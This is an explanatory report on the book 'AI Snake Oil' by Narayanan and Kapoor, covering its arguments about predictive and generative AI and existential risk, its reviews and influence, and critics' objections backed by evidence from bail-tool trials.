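# Reception of the Book "AI Snake Oil": Reviews, Influence and Criticism

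## What the book argues

In *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain to general readers which kinds of artificial intelligence work and which do not. Princeton University Press published the book on 24 September 2024. Narayanan is a professor and directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a doctoral student when the book came out, had worked on machine learning at Facebook. Snake oil is an old American name for a fraudulent remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", a definition Elizabeth Quill quotes in her Science News review, *A new book tackles AI hype*.

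Narayanan and Kapoor mostly try to separate the kinds of AI that work from the kinds that don't. They do not think that AI in general is a fraud, though the title can give that impression.

### From a talk to a book

In November 2019 Narayanan gave a talk at MIT, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, and put the slides online. The slides received tens of thousands of downloads and his tweets about them 2 million views, according to the authors' later account, *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project* (AI as Normal Technology). Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough.

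The slides sorted AI applications into three rough groups. Perception tasks, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, had seen rapid progress because they have a right answer for the machine to learn from. Tools that automate judgement, such as spam filters and hate speech detectors, were imperfect but improving. Tools that predict social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, were "fundamentally dubious". Narayanan's key claim about this last group was that AI does not predict social outcomes substantially better than manual scoring with a few features. He called the claim falsifiable and said contrary evidence would change his mind.

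Kapoor joined through a course on the limits of prediction, which Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in autumn 2020. Nearly every attempt at social prediction that the class studied had run into strong limits. The exception was a set of papers in which political scientists reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods at predicting civil wars. Narayanan and Kapoor checked the papers and found errors in each one. After they corrected these, the AI methods did no better than twenty-year-old methods.

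They began writing the book in mid-2022 and launched a newsletter at the same time, also called AI Snake Oil, where they later published their timetable. They submitted a first manuscript in September 2023 and the final one in January 2024, after answering more than 30 pages of comments from six peer reviewers. They finished the proofs in May, four months before publication, so they had seen ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) but could include very little from 2024. They knew the subject would change faster than they could write about it, and say they asked of every paragraph whether it would still be relevant in five years. It is fair to hold them to that demanding standard. A paperback with a new preface and epilogue followed in September 2025.

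### Three kinds of AI

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask the reader to imagine a world where the only word for any form of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After news of a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ask their car dealers about faster models, and swindlers do well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "AI" is a word of this sort, since ChatGPT and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants share a label and very little else. They therefore assess predictive AI, generative AI and the AI that moderates social media separately, and reach a different verdict on each.

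Narayanan and Kapoor are most critical of predictive AI, systems that forecast people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them. Courts use such systems to decide on bail, employers to screen applicants, and insurers to decide how long to pay for care. In one of the book's cases, an algorithm predicted that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. On the 17th day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying.

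The book's claim about predictive AI varies in strength, and a critic of the strongest version may largely accept the weakest. The strongest, which Quill quotes, is "Predictive AI not only does not work today, but will likely never work". Elsewhere, the book says that it "often does not work at all". Narayanan was more moderate still in Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* interview, where he said that the difficulty of prediction doesn't mean we should never use these tools, only that we should be sceptical and cautious.

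The reason they give throughout is that human behaviour is hard to predict and more computing power does not change that. In the *AI Snake Oil* exercises (2024), written for Princeton University's website, they add that the limit is intrinsic to what is being predicted and applies to people as much as to machines. For example, a risk tool would give the same score to three defendants who are the same age and have the same number of past offences and of relatives with criminal records, even if one is deeply remorseful, another was wrongfully arrested, and the third intends to complete the crime. Chance matters too, since a lost job or one large medical bill can change a person's life in ways that no earlier data recorded.

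The argument relies largely on two pieces of evidence from the 2019 slides. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 457 researchers tried to predict how each family's child would fare, using about 13,000 pieces of information on the family. The best models did hardly better than a linear formula with four variables. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, uses 137 features and was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for a simple regression on age and number of prior offences. Both results show that elaborate models add little to simple ones, but not that prediction is worthless. In a note to the same slides, Narayanan says that simple formulas often predict more accurately than human experts, which leaves open what a judge should use instead of the software.

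Besides poor accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss four other problems in their second chapter: the gap between a good prediction and a good decision, overautomation, the gaming that opaque systems invite, and the way such systems deepen existing inequalities. Their example of gaming is a plan to favour kidney transplant patients whom a model expected to live longest after surgery. The plan would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their kidneys, since failure at a younger age improved their chances of a transplant. Patients and doctors spotted the problem during consultation, and the planners dropped the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds to the pricing that the insurer Allstate proposed for Maryland in 2013, although the model behind it may have worked well. The proposal included large increases for customers over 62, possibly because older people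 shop around less.

They judge generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, quite differently. They call its progress "genuine and remarkable" and consider it useful to essentially every knowledge worker. But they fault companies for releasing immature, unreliable products to everybody at once, as if handing out free buzzsaws. Under the heading "Automating bullshit", they explain that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong because its training rewards text that sounds natural and "there is no source of truth during training". They also discuss deepfakes, and the artists and writers whose work went into the training data without consent or payment. Still, they are broadly positive about generative AI in the long run.

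In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly told Congress that AI would deal with harmful material on Facebook. Narayanan and Kapoor list seven reasons why AI won't solve content moderation, the detection and removal of posts that break a platform's rules. Some are technical, such as AI's weakness with context, but the main one is that people disagree about what the rules should be, which no technical advance would change. In Justin Hendrix's interview *AI Snake Oil* (2024), for the site Tech Policy Press, Narayanan illustrated this with the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which Facebook once took down amid an outcry. Facebook's policy staff had discussed the picture, decided against allowing it, and put it in the training material for moderators, although many people assumed that a crude nudity filter had removed it by mistake.

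*A sneak peek into the book*, an early preview from AI as Normal Technology, says that "AI can't make policy, only implement it." The authors expect AI to take over much of the detection work, including a good deal of the gruelling labour that platforms now send to low-income countries. They think people are still needed to decide what is allowed, hear appeals and notice new evasions, such as the coded slang of forums about eating disorders.

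Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people buy AI products that don't work. On the supply side, they blame companies that publish no evidence, researchers whose results nobody can reproduce, and journalists who rewrite press releases. On the demand side, they argue that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions", a phrase that has become something of a slogan. For example, a personnel department with a thousand applications for one post needs to get down to ten names. Software that picks them more or less at random has still done the job from the department's point of view, and it also provides an excuse. If that is right, exposing one bad product achieves little, because the overwhelmed department will buy another.

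### The argument about existential risk

Chapter 5 is about whether advanced AI is an existential threat, meaning one that could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The publisher's blurb for the 2025 edition of *AI Snake Oil* says the book explains "why AI isn't an existential risk". The authors' own summary, in AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, makes the weaker claim that popular discussion of the risk has "several shortcomings and fallacies", which would not prove that there is no risk. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee quotes the chapter at length in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, and the chapter's argument rests on four premises.

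1. Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes step by step. By AGI the authors mean AI that does most economically relevant tasks as effectively as any human. They picture the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung is more flexible than the one below. From special-purpose hardware it rises through programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning and pretrained models to models that follow instructions in plain language. Nobody knows what the next rung is or how many remain.

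2. Defenders can use AI too. Hackers have long had automated tools for finding bugs, and software has become safer on balance, because developers run the same tools first. The authors see no reason to think that an AI acting alone will be more capable than people working with AI.

3. A system able to carry out a vast plan would not misread its goal so crudely. The premise answers a familiar type of scenario, in which a machine takes a harmless instruction literally and wrecks the world in fulfilling it. Such a machine would need enormous understanding to succeed and almost none to make the mistake in the first place.

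4. Misuse by human beings is the nearer danger. What people will do with AI should worry us far more than what AI will do on its own.

The first premise is reassuring only if the ladder takes a long time to climb. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will because of the data AI needs. Most human knowledge is tacit, they argue, and beyond a certain point AI will improve only through long periods of interaction with people and the physical world. They cite self-driving cars as a precedent, since prototypes came early but reliable service took far longer than experts had expected. They apply similar reasoning to the fear that AI will start to improve itself and race ahead. Programmers have been automating their own work since the first compilers, so AI that helps to build AI continues an old trend. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule AGI out. They call it a "serious long-term possibility" and add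 that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". That last judgement is the part of the argument that events after January 2024 could most easily undermine.

### What the authors recommend, and where they stand

Their advice on catastrophic risk, which follows from the second and fourth premises, is to protect the potential targets. They argue that because dangerous viruses can already be made in a laboratory, governments should tighten laboratory security and regulate the components, which would help whether or not AI is involved. They expect less from research on aligning a future superintelligence, since nobody can test a technique on a system that does not exist.

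For the rest, they want regulation, but they are cautious about its form. Narayanan told Hendrix that rules work by shaping incentives and can create bad ones. American copyright law, for example, has made YouTube more attentive to rights holders than to ordinary users whose lawful videos are removed. They also want better research practices. In the preview of the book, they reported that none of 400 recent papers from leading AI conferences documented its methods fully enough for an independent team to verify the results, and that faulty use of AI had spread errors through at least 17 fields. They also argued there that companies should allow outside audits and should have to show that a system works before deploying it.

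The least expected proposal is the partial lottery, in which a university or grant committee makes part of its selection by chance instead of claiming to rank candidates it cannot tell apart. The idea fits the chapters on prediction. If nobody can foresee which of two good applicants will do better, a draw is at least honest, and it costs less than an algorithm. Finally, the authors recommend putting pressure on the institutions that buy AI. They urge buyers to demand explanations they can understand, citizens to protest against opaque decisions about them, and engineers to refuse to build snake oil.

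Narayanan and Kapoor now decline to identify with any of the three camps they describe in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The AI safety community treats catastrophic risk as a major concern and supports government intervention. Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, see technology as the solution and reject intervention. The AI ethics community focuses on harms already under way, such as discrimination, and regards talk of catastrophe as a distraction. Narayanan and Kapoor came out of AI ethics and once shared that last view, but gave it up because they think alarm about safety has made policymakers pay more attention to civil rights. Much of their technical and policy work is on AI safety, though they decline that label too. Their later project, AI as Normal Technology, also rejects both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

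Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that they are optimists. This annoyed one peer reviewer, who asked why they were taking a position on the future at all. Narayanan uses AI to build phonics apps for his children. He has long called himself a techno-optimist in public, which he told Hendrix shocked many of his followers.

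## Favourable reviews, year-end lists and influence

The American trade press, which reviews books before publication for booksellers and librarians, was the first to cover *AI Snake Oil*. On 17 June 2024 Publishers Weekly named the book among its top ten science titles for the autumn. The magazine's unsigned review, published the same day, was much less enthusiastic. The reviewer called the book a "capable examination of AI's limitations" and cited two of its examples. In 2022 the news site CNET used generative AI to write articles, many of which contained errors. A bail tool trained on national data did not account for the lower crime rate in Cook County, Illinois, and recommended jail for thousands of defendants who posed no threat. But the reviewer had seen much of the material on racial bias in face recognition and on data annotators' working conditions in other books, and concluded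 that this one "may not break new ground, but it gets the job done."

On its page for the book, Princeton University Press quotes this review as "[A] solid overview of AI's defects." The quotation is accurate, but the original sentence continues with "though" and the complaint about repetition. The press's extracts from Joshua Rothman's essay in The New Yorker and Edward Ongweso Jr.'s review in The New Republic also leave out the writers' objections. Publishers do this with almost every book, but it makes the quoted praise poor evidence of what a reviewer thought overall.

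Kirkus Reviews, another trade reviewer, was more enthusiastic and gave the book a star, its mark for books of exceptional merit. The Kirkus reviewer thought the advice would be useful to "nearly everyone" and found the authors' case convincing for human oversight of any decision that affects an individual, even if it costs more. The reviewer also liked the plain language, as did many later reviewers. *Good AI, bad AI*, a review in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, complained about a "clickbait title" but recommended the book as a serious primer for lay readers.

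Elizabeth Quill, who reviewed the book for Science News in September 2024, judged that the authors "squarely achieve their stated goal" of helping people tell AI that works from AI that doesn't. The book also helped her understand an error she had encountered while working on an article about oceans in the solar system. She had asked Google for examples that were not made of water, and its AI summary offered Enceladus, a moon of Saturn with a saltwater ocean. Quill found the explanation in the book's account of how chatbots learn to sound natural without learning what is true. She cautioned that some details might be out of date by the time readers opened the book, and she would have added that relying on generative AI can discourage critical thinking.

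Reece Rogers of WIRED valued the book for its vocabulary. In the passage the publisher quotes, Rogers adopted the book's distinction between predictive and generative AI and wrote that understanding AI starts with "coming to terms with the vagueness of the term".

### Appeal across politics

Leonora Cravotta reviewed the book for The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, and "highly" recommended it. The case she found most compelling was a sepsis detection tool that the health records company Epic launched in 2017 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic treated the model as a trade secret and reported a relative accuracy of 76 to 83 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50. The first independent study, published by the University of Michigan in 2021, put the figure at 63. It later emerged that Epic had been giving hospitals credits worth millions of dollars on conditions that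 included using the model. According to Cravotta, Epic withdrew the model in 2022.

The story of secret software that misses sepsis appeals to readers of any politics, but Cravotta and Quill seem to have interpreted the book quite differently. Quill stressed that society has deferred too much to the technology industry and that better regulation is essential. Cravotta did not mention regulation and put the responsibility on developers, sellers and users. Cravotta also reported that the authors think predictive AI has merit in some circumstances and hope it will improve, while Quill quoted their statement that it will probably never work. The authors' wording varies enough to support both readings, which may partly explain the book's wide appeal.

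Reviewers in India were also favourable. In *AI is Everywhere*, published in The Book Review, the reviewer called the book an "ideologically-agnostic, no-nonsense look" at AI and praised the authors for avoiding the debate about existential risk. This praise is odd because the book has a whole chapter on that debate. Timothy B. Lee named that chapter as his favourite.

### Year-end lists and a prize

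In September 2025 the authors reported on AI as Normal Technology that the book had been among Nature's 10 best books of 2024, Bloomberg's 49 and Forbes's 10 must-read technology books. The editors chose titles in very different ways, so the listings are not all equivalent.

*Nature*'s list is worth the most as a critical judgement because a named reviewer, Andrew Robinson, compiled it. He drew on Books in Brief, the journal's column of very short reviews, and called *AI Snake Oil* "one of the best on this controversial subject". Bloomberg's list comes from a yearly survey. Bloomberg Law's *Best Books 2025* (2025), which introduces the following year's edition, describes the respondents as chief executives, entrepreneurs, politicians, philanthropists and other people in the news. The 2024 list had 49 titles, so one respondent's recommendation was probably enough to put a book on it. The book's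 inclusion is evidence that it had reached somebody in business or public life, but it is hardly a judgement of the book's arguments.

Relayto's *Forbes 10 Must-Read Tech Books of 2024*, a repost of the Forbes list, names no judges and gives no criteria. Most of the ten books are about AI, including *The Singularity Is Nearer* by Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential progress to end with people merging with machines. Nobody could agree with both Kurzweil and the Princeton authors about where AI is going, so whoever compiled the list cannot have meant inclusion as an endorsement of either forecast.

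Princeton's engineering school also lists USA Today among the publications that recommended the book, and the Norwegian bookseller Akademika quotes a line naming it a notable book of the year in Behavioral Scientist, a magazine about research on human behaviour. The publisher's page mentions only a place on the shortlist for getAbstract's International Book Award, but getAbstract's *Companies Deploying AI Have a Powerful Role* (2025) names Narayanan and Kapoor as winners of the award for business impact in October 2025. getAbstract sells book summaries to companies, and its citation focuses on what a manager can do, such as running a careful pilot project before relying on a system and giving people a way to challenge its decisions. The citation gives no example of a company that did either because of the book, so "business impact" seems to describe the award category more than a measured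 effect.

### Policy, teaching and practice

David Karpf, who studies how political organisations use technology, called AI Snake Oil "one of the best books I've read this year" in a newsletter post from autumn 2024. His post also amounts to a reply to the charge that the book breaks no new ground. Karpf said that predictive AI is just the "big data" boom of ten or fifteen years earlier under a new name. Writers such as Cathy O'Neil and Virginia Eubanks had already identified the problems with that boom. If the industry is selling the same thing again, somebody needs to repeat the criticism, and Karpf thought two computer scientists could do it with a technical authority that most critics, himself included, lack. He also found it refreshing that they knew they needed to involve social scientists.

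The book also changed how Karpf saw his own work, and few other reviewers reported so specific an effect. In a 2016 study of data analysis in activist groups, he had warned that an organisation might use data to avoid making decisions. After reading Narayanan and Kapoor's similar remarks about broken institutions, he concluded that the danger had grown, because AI companies now promise machines that will replace scientists and civil servants, and an organisation that believes them can stop making hard choices altogether.

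The economist Diane Coyle, on her blog The Enlightened Economist, found the book "well-informed, clear and persuasive" and recommended it as an antidote to exaggerated fears and claims. Simon Boulter (2026) made much the same point at greater length in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, in the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He compared "AI" to what the linguist Uwe Pörksen called plastic words, vague terms with a scientific air, like "management" or "resource", that crowd out more exact ones. He found the authors' criticism of big technology companies more compelling because they built it from cases rather than starting from a polemical position, and he considered the book a useful guide for policymakers. His one serious complaint was that the authors never ask whether AI discourages people, especially the young, from the long, unstructured thinking that its own problems require. Quill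 had briefly raised the same worry almost two years earlier.

John Warner (2024), in *Avoiding AI Snake Oil*, a column for the news site Inside Higher Ed, started from a survey of chief technology officers at American colleges. Some 46 per cent were very or extremely enthusiastic about AI's potential, but almost two-thirds said that institutions were not ready for it. Warner advised them to read *AI Snake Oil* together with Lindsay Weinberg's *Smart University*, which is about the surveillance of students. These officers have a say in what colleges buy, so they are close to the readers the authors most need if they want institutions to stop buying bad software.

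In *Navigating the AI Hype*, published at Stanford University, Komal Vij (2025) called the book an "indispensable contribution". Vij's example was a model for pneumonia patients that rated people with asthma as low-risk because of a pattern in its training data. Acting on its ratings would have meant sending these patients home early, which could have killed them. The example clearly illustrates the book's rule that a good prediction is not the same as a good decision.

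Jack Goodman, who reviewed the book for the British think tank HEPI in *The Future of AI Is Uncertain, And It's Up to Us*, was less satisfied than others in education. He welcomed a "layman's roadmap" but found very little in it about universities. He also thought the authors' experience of teaching at Princeton was of limited help to institutions that are not rich, privileged and tiny. Goodman runs a company that sells study support to universities, so the gap he noticed is in his own line of business, but his observation is fair.

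Reviewers writing for practitioners tended to value the book's advice on buying AI. Jean Gazis, reviewing an advance copy for online merchants in Practical Ecommerce's *'AI Snake Oil' Sorts Promise from Hype*, recommended it to anyone deciding how to implement AI. LLRX's *Recognizing And Dealing With AI Snake Oil*, a May 2025 review on a site about legal research and technology, called it "essential reading for lawyers and policymakers". The reviewer singled out the book's example of dozens of papers that claimed to predict court decisions with high accuracy. Many of the models had been given text from the judge's written opinion, which exists only once the case is over, and without that text their predictive power vanished. The same reviewer found the book repetitive and at times too negative, and did not consider it great literature.

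As late as October 2026, Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics and data science, called the book's critique of business practice "excellent" in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil* (Collins, 2026), though he considered some of the book's other arguments shallow. He agreed that many firms sell needlessly complex and opaque algorithms, and that desperate buyers are just as easy to find.

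### The comparison with *The AI Con*

About seven months after *AI Snake Oil*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a much harsher attack on AI hype. LLRX's *Book Review* of July 2025 compared the two books. The reviewer agreed with Bender and Hanna on many points, including data centres' energy consumption and the temptation for governments to spend less on social services once AI is available, but found Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis and recommendations more convincing.

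One reason was Narayanan and Kapoor's training in computer science. The more important one was that they admit from the start that generative AI is already useful. Bender and Hanna do not, and they prefer names like "synthetic text extruding machine" to the usual terms. The reviewer described an interview in which the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who does not speak French, told Bender and Hanna that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short stay in Paris. They answered that he should have looked at French newspapers and asked Parisians for tips.

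The reviewer also accused *The AI Con* of conflating older predictive systems with chatbots, so that failures in credit scoring appear to be evidence against ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two separately, which makes them more persuasive, because someone who uses a chatbot every day and finds it useful can accept all their criticism of bail software without doubting that experience.

The comparison depends on who is making it. The LLRX reviewer is a former schoolteacher who is sure that AI would have improved their lessons, and who recommends the enthusiast Ethan Mollick as an alternative to Bender and Hanna. A reader who thinks generative AI does more harm than good could count the same concessions as a weakness. One Goodreads reader was troubled by how optimistic Narayanan and Kapoor were about generative AI and by their silence on its environmental costs, which Bender and Hanna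 discuss. The LLRX reviewer did prefer the style of *The AI Con*.

### Sales, ratings and influence

The authors announced in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the book had sold about 8,000 copies by the week after publication. They had given some 50 talks, interviews and podcasts in the previous couple of months. This is a strong start for a university press, though first-week figures usually include months of advance orders and are a poor guide to later sales. Penguin published an Indian edition the same month, priced at 699 rupees.

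By March 2026 the book had 2,126 ratings on Goodreads and 358 written reviews.

| Stars | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 553 | 26% |
| 4 | 944 | 44% |
| 3 | 531 | 25% |
| 2 | 76 | 4% |
| 1 | 22 | 1% |

The mean rating is 3.91 out of 5. The small number of hostile ratings is not surprising, because Goodreads members choose what they read and mostly avoid books they expect to dislike. Some of the written reviews suggest possible reasons for the many three-star ratings. One reader who had just finished several other books on AI did not find this one "groundbreaking", a view similar to that of the Publishers Weekly reviewer. Sebastian Gebski, a more technical reader, gave no stars because he had realised the book was not meant for him. He had hoped for a close look at how modern models reason and at their limits, and he warned engineers away, but he allowed that others might really enjoy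 it.

There is much more evidence that people noticed the book than that anyone acted on it. Its influence is easiest to see in teaching. The authors wrote it with courses in mind and published exercises to go with it, and LaGuardia Community College in New York includes it in a list of readings on AI for teachers. The listing shows that someone on the staff thought the book worth recommending, but not that any class has read it. Warner told technology officers to read it, but did not report that any of them had turned down a product as a result. The favourable reviewers and getAbstract do not name any law or purchasing rule that changed because of it.

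The authors were already well known, which makes the book's effect harder to isolate. TIME put both of them on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023, a year before publication, and their newsletter has had about 50,000 readers. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, recommended the book on a Harvard reading list. He recalled a webinar at which someone asked the journalist Karen Hao for books on AI and Hao suggested AI Snake Oil, meaning the newsletter.

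The authors are still known for the book, even among people who reject their later work. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology critic Audrey Watters argued against their later idea that AI is a "normal technology", but she introduced them to the audience by mentioning their "2024 bestseller" (Watters, 2026).

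## Objections about prediction, markets and power

The economist Jason Furman and the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. both praised parts of *AI Snake Oil* but disliked its recommendations. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are unfair to algorithms and misunderstand markets. Ongweso, by contrast, thinks they are too easy on the AI industry, as he argues in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*. Boulter later remarked that readers' opinions of the book would depend as much on their view of contemporary capitalism as on their view of AI. That is true of some of these objections, but others are about facts, and there is now a good deal of evidence on bail.

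### Are judges any better?

In his November 2024 Goodreads review, Furman called the chapter on existential risk masterful but thought the chapters on prediction failed to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe algorithms that get bail decisions wrong. Furman replies that judges are terrible at these decisions too, because they have little time and information, and that the authors ignore research in which algorithms help. The book also describes interview software whose scores change with an applicant's clothes or choice of words, and Furman thinks these sway human interviewers as well, probably more. He finds the authors too fatalistic, arguing that although nobody can predict perfectly, a forecast is still worth having if it beats a coin toss and comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.

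Neither side of the argument over hiring software offers a measurement. Saying that people have the same weakness is a poor defence of the software, which is sold partly as free from human bias. But an employer choosing between software and interviewers needs to know which is worse, and a list of the software's failures doesn't show that.

There is far more evidence on bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' decisions with those an algorithm would have made. The comparison is difficult because a court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge lets them go. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in lending, where a refused application leaves no repayment record to show whether software that would have approved it was right. Kleinberg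 and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom are stricter than others. The defendants whom lenient judges release give some idea of how those whom strict judges jail would have behaved. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

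In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have. Courthouse News reports a more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan, that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about which defendants are risky.

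Furman is right that judges often do badly and that serious research supports him. But these studies measure how good judges' and algorithms' decisions are, and don't show what happens to crime or jail numbers once a court adopts a tool.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid for and dozens of American jurisdictions use. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the tool's output in a random half of their bail hearings. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. It scores, from 1 to 6, the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new offence, and it flags some defendants as a risk for violence.

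The commissioners gave the score some weight. Among defendants who scored 5 for new offences, 45 per cent were released without cash bail when the commissioner had the score, against 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in the outcomes that the county hoped to improve, which were new offences, violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness. New offences followed in 28 per cent of cases with the tool and 27 per cent of those without. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred hardly anybody. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave after release without bail but behave if they had to pay.

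Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the same trial, about 40 per cent of the total. They found that the tool did not make human decisions more accurate. When the tool and the court differed, the tool was usually harsher. In 20.7 per cent of hearings held without it, the court chose release where the tool would have recommended cash bail, while the reverse happened in 9.4 per cent. Following its recommendations would have meant demanding money from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

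In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a trial of the same tool, the PSA, in four counties. Judges there make the first decision from a file, without hearing from anybody, which fits Furman's description of them. In 52.7 per cent of the cases decided without the tool, the judge demanded cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When judges saw the recommendation, the share fell to 46.1 per cent. The tool also predicted rearrest better than chance. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing its recommendation, 9.8 per cent of those it would also have released were rearrested within two years, compared with 17.4 per cent of the rest.

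So the PSA looks stricter than the commissioners of Dane County and more lenient than the judges of Utah. This supports Furman's demand for a human comparison, because neither place could have decided whether to adopt the tool from its error rate alone. A good result in one court is also weak evidence of how the tool will do in another. A defender of algorithms could object that the PSA is crude, and that the model Kleinberg and colleagues simulated might do better in a trial. Perhaps it would, but courts actually use tools like the PSA.

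### From prediction to decision

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Furman does not depend on judges making good decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which they wrote with two colleagues before the book, concedes that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but argues that a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Kleinberg and other researchers had compared a large class of policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across any real policy problem of this kind.

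Bail shows why they might be right. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups. Some would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did, and some would offend regardless. Bail would prevent an offence in the third group and cause one in the fourth. A risk score estimates only what a defendant would do without bail, so it cannot identify the people whom bail would stop from offending. If there are as few of them as there seem to be in Dane County, even a perfect score could achieve very little. The Princeton authors and the people who ran the trials largely agree on this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem, and its co-authors include Narayanan and Kapoor as well as Imai and Ben-Michael.

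Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tools fail on people who differ from those in the training data. Their example was again the PSA, the bail tool used in Cook County. Its developers used nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. In those data, 7 per cent of released defendants with the highest score for violence were rearrested for a violent crime. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* found that the figure in Cook County was about 1 per cent, almost the same as for defendants the tool had not flagged for violence.

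This comparison has the weakness D'Amour describes, because it covers only people whom judges released, and more than half of the "high risk" defendants stayed in jail. If judges held the most dangerous ones, the true risk was higher than the comparison shows. The county also saw some improvement. Shortly after it adopted the tool, the share of defendants in nonviolent, non-weapons cases who were released without paying rose from 52 to 67 per cent.

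An invented example shows how a tool that beats judges in one county can still do harm in another. County A has 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would offend if released. Its judges jail 300 people, including 150 of the future offenders. A tool trained on the county's records also selects 300 to jail, but catches 200 of the future offenders. County B then adopts the tool unchanged. Its 1,000 defendants have the same ages and criminal records as those in County A, so the tool again selects 300 to jail. But each defendant in County B is only a fifth as likely to offend, so there are only 60 future offenders, of whom the tool catches 40. County B's judges know that offending is rarer there and, without the tool, would jail just 50 people, including 15 future offenders.

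| | Jailed | Jailed needlessly | Offenders released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A, judges | 300 | 150 | 150 | 70% |
| County A, tool | 300 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| County B, judges | 50 | 35 | 45 | 92% |
| County B, tool | 300 | 260 | 20 | 72% |

In County A the tool is better than the judges in every respect. In County B it catches 25 offenders whom the judges would have released, but it also needlessly jails 225 more people, nine for each extra offender caught. Some voters might accept that trade-off, which does not arise in County A.

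The tool still ranks people correctly in County B, where the people jailed on its scores are more than four times as likely to offend as the rest. A higher cut-off would therefore undo much of the harm. Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the PSA in Kentucky, similarly told The Appeal that courts should regularly recalibrate the scores to local conditions, but added that many courts don't collect the data to do it. Cook County is a good argument against using a national tool without adjusting it, but a weaker one against prediction in general.

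Much of the remaining disagreement between Furman and the authors is about who bears the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the known flaws. Furman would compare each system with the alternative, which he thinks is often worse. No trial can settle this, because it depends on whether you worry more about introducing a bad new system or keeping a bad old one.

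### Pay in Kenya

Furman objects more angrily to the book's economics. The book contrasts OpenAI's data annotators in Kenya, who earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour labeling examples for AI to learn from, with engineers who make nearly a million dollars at the same $80 billion company. Furman calls this "pure demagoguery" and thinks the annotators' pay should be compared with what they could earn elsewhere. The book also reports that annotation firms recruit prisoners, refugees and people in collapsing economies. Furman sees some good even in this, because these people struggle to find any work.

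Furman has chosen the right comparison for judging whether the jobs leave Kenyans worse off, and the engineers' salaries are irrelevant to that question. But he gives no figures for local wages, so he has not shown that the jobs are good ones even by his own test. He also leaves out the work itself, which often means going through large amounts of hateful and disturbing material. Prisoners also fit his argument poorly, because he assumes that people are free to turn the job down.

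The authors seem instead to be asking how a rich industry should share its gains. You can believe that an annotator is better off with the job and still think two dollars an hour is unfair. Wage data would not settle that disagreement because it is about values.

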